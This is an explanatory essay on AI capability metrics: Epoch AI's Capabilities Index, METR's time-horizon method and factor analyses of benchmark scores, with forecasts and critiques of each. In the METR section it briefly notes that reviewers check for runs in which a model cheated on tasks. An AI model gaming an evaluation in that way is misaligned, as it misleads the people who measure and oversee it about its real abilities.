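| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 (anchor) | 130 (anchor) |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 (anchor) | 150 (anchor) |

The anchors match by construction, but the other four models have moved by at most a point and a half, which is about five weeks of progress.

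### Growth and the projection to 2028

Among models that were the best available at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rounds to 0.6. A year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or 13 ECI points.

The rate doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, leaving out a random subset of benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period mattered more. Their main estimate uses data from 2023 onward, and adding the sparse results from earlier years lowered the rate to 0.42.

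Extending the main trend for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, or about 192 on the ECI scale. The slower rate gave 3.8 units, or about 177. Ho and colleagues estimated that the higher figure corresponds to tasks that take humans about 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Capability could end up lower if computing power grows more slowly, or higher if AI speeds up AI research. Using only data up to September 2024, the same method slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models became the most capable.

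So far the projection has held up well. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of 13 points a year gives 161 in June 2026, and the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Epoch AI now puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which would give about 195 in October 2028. By mid-August no newer model had beaten Fable 5, which left the best score two points below Epoch AI's trend line, but earlier leaders had also gone unbeaten for three months or more. These data end before GPT-6 Astra and cover less than a third of the three years. Even if the index could be forecast perfectly, we wouldn't know from the forecast what a model at 192 can do.

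### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

The same capability estimates offer a way to measure algorithmic progress, the rate that Cotra and Davidson got badly wrong. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

C = k ln F + b

k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, since those share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Ten times as much computation then adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, about eight months of progress at the frontier.

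With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer could therefore match the previous year's capability with about a sixth of the computation, since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about six. Just over half of the annual gain of 0.55 units would have happened even if computation had not grown.

The sixfold figure is twice the threefold rate that Crox used to grade the compute forecasts, but it is very uncertain. Since k is in the exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference to the result:

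| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

A low k attributes less of the improvement to computation and more to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1× (no progress at all) to 50×. Other methods don't narrow this range much. Estimating k from all the models at once gives about 3×, which is probably an underestimate because newer models have both better algorithms and more computation. A plain regression on computation and release date gives 20×. All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one, and there was too little data to check this.

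### Who chooses the benchmarks

Nobody sets the weights of the ECI by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the ranking. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis placed Claude Opus 5 a point above Fable 5, while the ECI gave Opus 5 a score of 159 and Fable 5 a score of 161. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the two tied at 161. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. By 1 September, the general scores were 161.6 for Opus 5 and 162.5 for Fable 5, with intervals that overlapped almost completely. Epoch AI refits all the models together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again.

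The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score because many benchmarks don't publish more detailed results. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make its questions count about twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

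For the software-only index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates models' capabilities from software tests alone. Claude models tend to do better on this version than on the general index, and worse on the maths version (Epoch AI, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, 2026). But Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether AI is improving faster at software than at maths.

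AI companies can apply the method to tests that outsiders never see. Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April, Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, and changed the wording a day later to distinguish the two indexes. Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version, show a gap of 22 points between o3 and the lower-scoring GPT-4o. The gap is 18 points in Epoch AI's data, and the four-point difference equals about three months of progress.

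*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a mistake in the first published version of that index. Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and it set the October model to 130 instead of the June one. It corrected this in its next system card. If Epoch AI made the same mistake, the gap between the October model and GPT-5 would increase from 16 points to 20, and growth would increase from 14 points a year to 18, with no change in the models.

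### Epoch AI's own account of the limits

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because the index should reflect a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Its main use is to compare models from different periods. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same pace as the score.

Epoch AI also warns that developers may report only their flattering results, which is one reason it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the index may understate how far behind they are.

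Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of training by comparing benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported results on with benchmarks they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two or three months' progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps as large, so this one may be due to chance. The comparison could also miss much of this training, because a company can train for a test without publishing a score on it.

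The index excludes speed and price, and its benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is excellent in its own field. A system that was superb at designing machine-learning experiments but mediocre at everything else might speed up AI research considerably, and a forecaster relying on the ECI to detect this would miss it.

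## Choosing a scale: how long the task takes a human

An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same index. METR's time horizon comes from almost the same equation, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so the result is in minutes and hours. The drawback is that METR can use only tasks for which it knows that time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out the corresponding advantage of Epoch AI's index, which can combine many benchmarks because it needs no outside measure of difficulty.

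### Timing people and running models

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as completing a single word of code, take a few seconds. One of the longest is to build a program for processing payments, which has to match transactions across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words, and experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

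METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They get much the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian say that each task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

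METR then runs the model on each task six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The calculation doesn't include how long the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for two hours.

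The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses. If the logarithms are to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The slope α determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. σ equals 80% when its input is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386 ÷ α doublings below h.

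For GPT-5, METR's original estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time. The first is 2.45 doublings longer than the second, so α is 1.386 ÷ 2.45, or 0.565. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. With h and α known, the equation gives a prediction for a task of any length:

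| Human time | Distance from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.1 doublings shorter | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 2.45 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 doublings shorter | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | none | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.8 doublings longer | 26% |
| 16 hours | 2.8 doublings longer | 17% |

The 50% is an average across two-hour tasks, many of which a model either always completes or always fails. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every run had a 50% chance of success.

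METR also restricts what counts as one task. It has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that nobody could have understood before. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### How the estimates have moved

METR published the method in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used 170 tasks and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take a human a few seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

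In January 2026 METR revised the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others. It also re-estimated 14 of the models.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| …of which METR had timed people on | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
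| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The recent trend got steeper because the horizons of the older models in it fell and those of the newer ones rose. GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons were among those that changed most, were released 21 months apart. Between these same two models, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the original suite, or once every 5.2 months, and 5.9 times on the revised suite, or once every 3.6 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

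METR made another, smaller correction in March, fixing a mistake in the regularization of its fitted curves. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that by the end of the year agents would likely succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

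Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost perhaps a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

METR nevertheless produced a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Cotra's guess about 24-hour tasks was narrowly right. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement, and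 models do worse on the open-ended tasks.

It is tempting to check the new rate against the old chart. Going from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's figure. But the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the January revision had already shown how much that matters. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, warned that nothing guarantees longer tasks will preserve the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI that held on the old suite. (Even there it was uneven, with tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes almost equally hard for the models.)

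### Error bars

METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 doublings above it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6 could be about four and a half months of progress behind the estimate or nine months ahead. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

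The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves most of the longest tasks at least sometimes, there is little data beyond the point where its success rate drops to half, so adding or removing a handful of tasks can move the estimate by hours. When METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

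The first chart had the same problem on a smaller scale. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none between two and four hours. The smooth curve had to fit both results, so it crossed 50% at 59 minutes, although the success rates themselves might suggest a 50% horizon of about two hours.

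The human times also contain errors, and METR's intervals leave most of these out because the fit treats each task's length as known. METR combined attempts using the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would have given task lengths about 25% longer. It also dropped failed attempts, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But a failure after six hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours.

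*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Random error in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations.

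If METR's testers were slow, and every task really takes a person half as long as recorded, then horizons of one, two and four hours become 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Each horizon is wrong by the same factor, but each is still double the one before. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's growth rate more than its levels. The error does affect a forecast of when the horizon will reach a fixed threshold. A factor of 2.3 shifts that date by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

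Errors that grow with the length of the task change the measured doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have recorded shorter times for those tasks than an ordinary tester would have needed. Suppose the times for short tasks are right, but a task recorded as eight hours would take an ordinary tester 16. Models that seemed to improve from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months, would really have improved from one hour to 16, doubling every three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

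METR argues that errors in task length have little effect on the trend because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error of one doubling in the longest tasks changes the slope over that whole range by less than 8%. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker defence of the trend since 2024, which covers far fewer doublings and depends more on the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. In its note on the method's limits, METR acknowledges that a consistent mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point it credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

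### Tidy tasks and a small pool of testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks it is hard to say what of substance the chart measures. He starts from METR's own list of what its tasks have in common. A program can score the result, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom short, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. Real work often differs on every count. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

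METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and says that models do substantially worse when someone judges their output as a whole than when a program checks it. It disagrees about what this implies for the trend. A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the method, notes that the growth rate was similar on messy and tidy tasks. If that holds, messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope. But even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of messiness.

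Since then OpenAI has published figures from its own research work, which nobody designed as a benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. We can put these numbers through METR's equation, treating each band as a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

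| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points per month are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October horizon of a little over two hours is a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured in November. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 50% doubling was somewhat slower than on METR's tasks but of the same order, which supports METR's view that the trend carries over to other tasks better than the level does.

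The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes the 80% figures. He gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap comes from how METR defines task length. Its two-hour task takes two hours for a new hire or contractor who has never seen the code. An expert who knows the project can be much faster, by up to tenfold according to estimates Naam cites. That would explain most of the difference at 50%, but not a factor of 33 or 41 at 80%.

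Witkin's second complaint is about the people METR timed. Most of the longer tasks in the original suite came from a collection called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They made 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in the suite, about three per task. Witkin considers this far too few to represent software engineers in general, and he objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slowness.

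By Witkin's own description, bonuses offset some of the incentive that hourly pay gave testers to work slowly. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time testers spent on the task, and the fastest got their full rate for that time on top. If a task averages four hours, an engineer on $80 an hour earns $80 by taking an extra hour but risks losing a $320 bonus for being fastest. Someone with no hope of being fastest still has a reason to go slowly. METR accepts that its testers are unrepresentative in at least one respect, since top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. ErnestScribbler's results imply that a bias of this kind would change the horizons a lot but the doubling time very little, provided it was about the same for short and long tasks.

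Contamination might distort the trend more. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions online, so models may have seen them in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's suite. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. If newer models have memorised more of this material than older ones, part of the measured growth comes from memorisation.

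### Success half the time

When the Mythos estimate came out in May 2026, some forecasters worried that the model had exceeded the range the chart could measure. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that it had done so only at "the arbitrary 50% success level". He argues that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and that a chart of what models can do half the time doesn't address it. The same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success, and more at 95%. Naam puts the model's horizon at four hours for 80% success and at 16 hours or more for 50%.

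METR doesn't dispute that some work requires a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at much the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates to each other. This similarity is weak evidence because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Suppose a new model matches GPT-5 on short tasks but solves more of the very long ones, so that the best-fitting curve is flatter. If the 50% horizon rises from 137 to 180 minutes while the curve's slope, α, falls from 0.565 to 0.4, the 80% horizon drops from 25 minutes to 16, even though the model is no worse at anything. METR admits in its note that the 80% figure was something of an afterthought and that a more flexible curve would be better, given enough tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different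 statistical model, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

The 99% horizon can't yet be measured reliably. GPT-5's curve reaches 99% success at tasks of about 29 seconds, but that number comes from the shape of the curve, not from a count of GPT-5's rare failures. METR estimates that a proper measurement would need around 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with almost no broken ones among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

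*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's 50% success threshold is too high, because people fail at long tasks too. If only 40% of skilled testers finish an eight-hour task, a model that finishes it 45% of the time is already better than they are, but METR would give it a horizon of less than eight hours. Horizons have risen much more steeply when measured against the testers' own success rate. But METR's testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, so a standard based on their failures would make the models look better than they are. Which threshold to use depends on the event being forecast. A tool that works half the time can help a researcher who checks every result, but not a company that sends the output straight to customers.

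### Whether length is one property

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions the assumption behind this scale, that the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Some tasks take long because they need an original idea, others because they need persuasion or a lot of digging. If the hours don't measure a single property, then a model's progress from one-minute to one-hour programming tasks is weak evidence of when it will make a scientific discovery.

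One reply in the comments is that a trend can be useful without a theory behind it. Nobody derived from first principles that lower pretraining loss would go with better performance on so many tasks, but it did. On that view, human time only needs to predict where models fail, and on METR's software tasks it does. Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relationship across the suite as a whole. But METR's own follow-up found only a weak one for questions about videos, and OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, and whether a model could do it. The METR author who reports OpenAI's result says he still doesn't know why.

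So the measure is meaningful despite the objection, at least for well-specified software work. The objection is much stronger against a forecaster who applies the measure to other work. Such forecasts are also likely to run into trouble, according to the essay, because a benchmark needs tasks with known, checkable answers. AI companies can train on those tasks, so a model's score will tend to overstate its ability at everything else. METR concedes most of this. It observes in its note that companies train heavily on anything a program can grade, so to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do.

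Nobody has defined very long horizons, either. People do most months-long projects together, but METR's tasks are for one person with no manager or colleagues to consult. In the note's example, a three-year horizon could mean that a model can complete a three-year project with the feedback a human employee would get, or that it can do so without any feedback. None of the tasks the note is based on involved going back and forth with a person, so they could not be used to decide between the two meanings.

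## Checking whether one number is enough

The ECI and the time horizon both come from a formula that rates each model's ability with a single number. A model that is brilliant at coding but poor at interpreting images gets a number in between, which doesn't show the difference. Researchers can check how much information this loses by looking at a table of models' scores, because the scores form a different pattern when models differ in several separate abilities than when they differ in only one.

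### Finding the main direction

Suppose four models have taken three tests:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Q | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| R | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| S | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Here the best weights are equal, so this combination, the first principal component, amounts to the average. (In real data the weights usually differ a little, and researchers first rescale the tests so that each has the same spread.)

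Every test in the table has a mean of 50. The squared distances of the twelve scores from 50 add up to 6,800. If we replace each score with its model's average, the total is 6,000. The first component therefore explains 6,000 ÷ 6,800, or 88%, of the variance.

The other 12% also has a pattern. P and S are 10 points better at coding and 10 points worse at vision than their averages suggest, and the reverse is true of Q and R. This pattern is the second component. If one company made P and S and another made Q and R, the pattern would show what each company had concentrated on. A buyer who knew only the averages would expect S to beat R by 20 points at vision, but they tie.

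Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers need to know how large one could be by chance. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the real components that are larger than nearly all the corresponding random ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The first component explained as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 1.8. The second explained as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, below the 1.6 that chance could produce, so only the first was kept.

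Factor analysis is similar to PCA, but it models only the variation that the tests share, leaving out noise and other variation specific to each test. A factor that explains 75% of the shared variance therefore explains less than 75% of the total variance.

### One factor dominates almost every table

Psychologists developed these methods to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. In human samples the general factor usually explains 40–50% of the variance in test scores.

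Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger general factor in AI than in people. Across 591 models and 12 tests, every pair of tests correlated positively. The mean correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Several had hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little noise. Nine of the tests were groups of questions from the same benchmark, MMLU, and none of the twelve tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may have inflated the factor.

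Other early studies found more than one dimension of capability. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, and an average score would not show this trade-off. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the statistical fit was poor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first component reflected general capability, the second leaned toward reasoning and the third toward programming. Together the three explained about 97% of the variance.

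Those models are now old, but studies from 2026 found similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used thousands of open models from a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores mainly from technical reports. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered only creative tasks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered only cybersecurity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's data, as Zhu did, so those two results aren't independent.

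| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | almost 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of shared variance) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
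| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

There is less agreement about how many smaller factors accompany the main one. Zhu's parallel analysis kept one factor and Kearns's kept five. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors passed the test. Sample size partly explains these differences. With thousands of models, chance produces only tiny factors, so even a weak real factor is detectable.

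Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled the broadest table, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though more than three-quarters of it was empty. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors, and two factors worked best. In the parts of the table without gaps, two components explained over 90% of the variance, but those parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks and only six models.

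### Claudiness and other leftovers

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight, as would be expected if one general ability affected all the scores, but it explained only about half of the variance. Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023, which include hard tests of vision, computer use and long projects. That variety probably explains much of the gap between this figure and the ones in the table, although Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

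The second component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests of computer use and office work, and it had negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini were both at the other end, so the component doesn't track overall strength. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

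The residuals of the equation behind the ECI, which are the differences between predicted and actual scores, show a similar pattern. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google DeepMind into tasks with images. It doesn't independently confirm Claudiness, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

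Zeng and Papailiopoulos, using a different collection, also found a second factor, which separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Epoch AI had listed three of the five models at the coding end as especially Claude-like.

Negative correlations between residuals, the parts of the scores left after removing the first component, can arise from arithmetic alone. When the first component is close to a plain average, each model's residuals must add up to about zero, so a surplus on one test requires a deficit elsewhere. With five tests, the expected mean correlation is −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25. Krakauer removed the first component from five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation. The positive correlations are better evidence of it. Models with a surplus in competition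 mathematics tended to have one in graduate-level science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and coding.

### Why the skills may still not advance together

If we gave a spelling test and a long-jump contest to children aged four to sixteen, the results would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even though practising one does not improve the other. AI models' scores can correlate for a similar reason. A newer model has usually had more computation, better algorithms and more training data of every kind, so it beats an older one at most things, even when the skills are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that this raises correlations between benchmarks whose results span many years. The median rank correlation among 17 of the benchmarks it tracks is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

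Skills can share a perfect common factor even if they improve at different speeds. In the earlier example of a job that needs two skills, A rises by 30 points a year and B by 6. If one new model appears each year, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and once they are rescaled to have the same spread, the first component explains 100% of the variance. Rescaling removes the fact that matters most to the forecaster, that A improves five times as fast as B. One number would still be enough in a limited sense, because B's score can be calculated exactly from A's, and a forecaster could set the threshold at the A score where B is good enough. But the correlation only describes trends that have been steady so far. If progress on B stalled, the forecast would fail, and the forecaster could not have seen this from the analysis.

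Researchers can remove the effect of time by subtracting the typical score of models released at the same date from each model's score. They can then check whether a model that is ahead of its time in mathematics is also ahead in coding. In Krakauer's data, it usually was. The share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and the correlations between tests still averaged 0.71. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, but the uncertainty range for that change ran from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

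Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date, which lowered the mean correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size, and reports that it breaks up into several factors once the statistical model includes size. That second result is less telling than it sounds. A version without size, which only stretched the scores near the top and bottom of each test, broke up in almost the same way, into factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The stretching seems to have done most of the work. (In Zhu's data a similar transformation had the opposite effect and made the first factor larger.)

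Date and size each account for part of the common factor, but much of it remains after adjusting for either. The remainder may reflect a general ability, but it may also reflect money, since a company that can afford better data and more training in one field can usually afford them in others.

The choice of models also affects how much a single number explains. On the first component in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, GPT-5.5 scores highest and Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scores lowest. Almost any test would separate those two. Half of the models that Ilić and Gignac studied had about seven billion parameters or fewer. Forecasters usually fit trends to frontier models, which are much more alike, so general ability should explain less of the difference between them.

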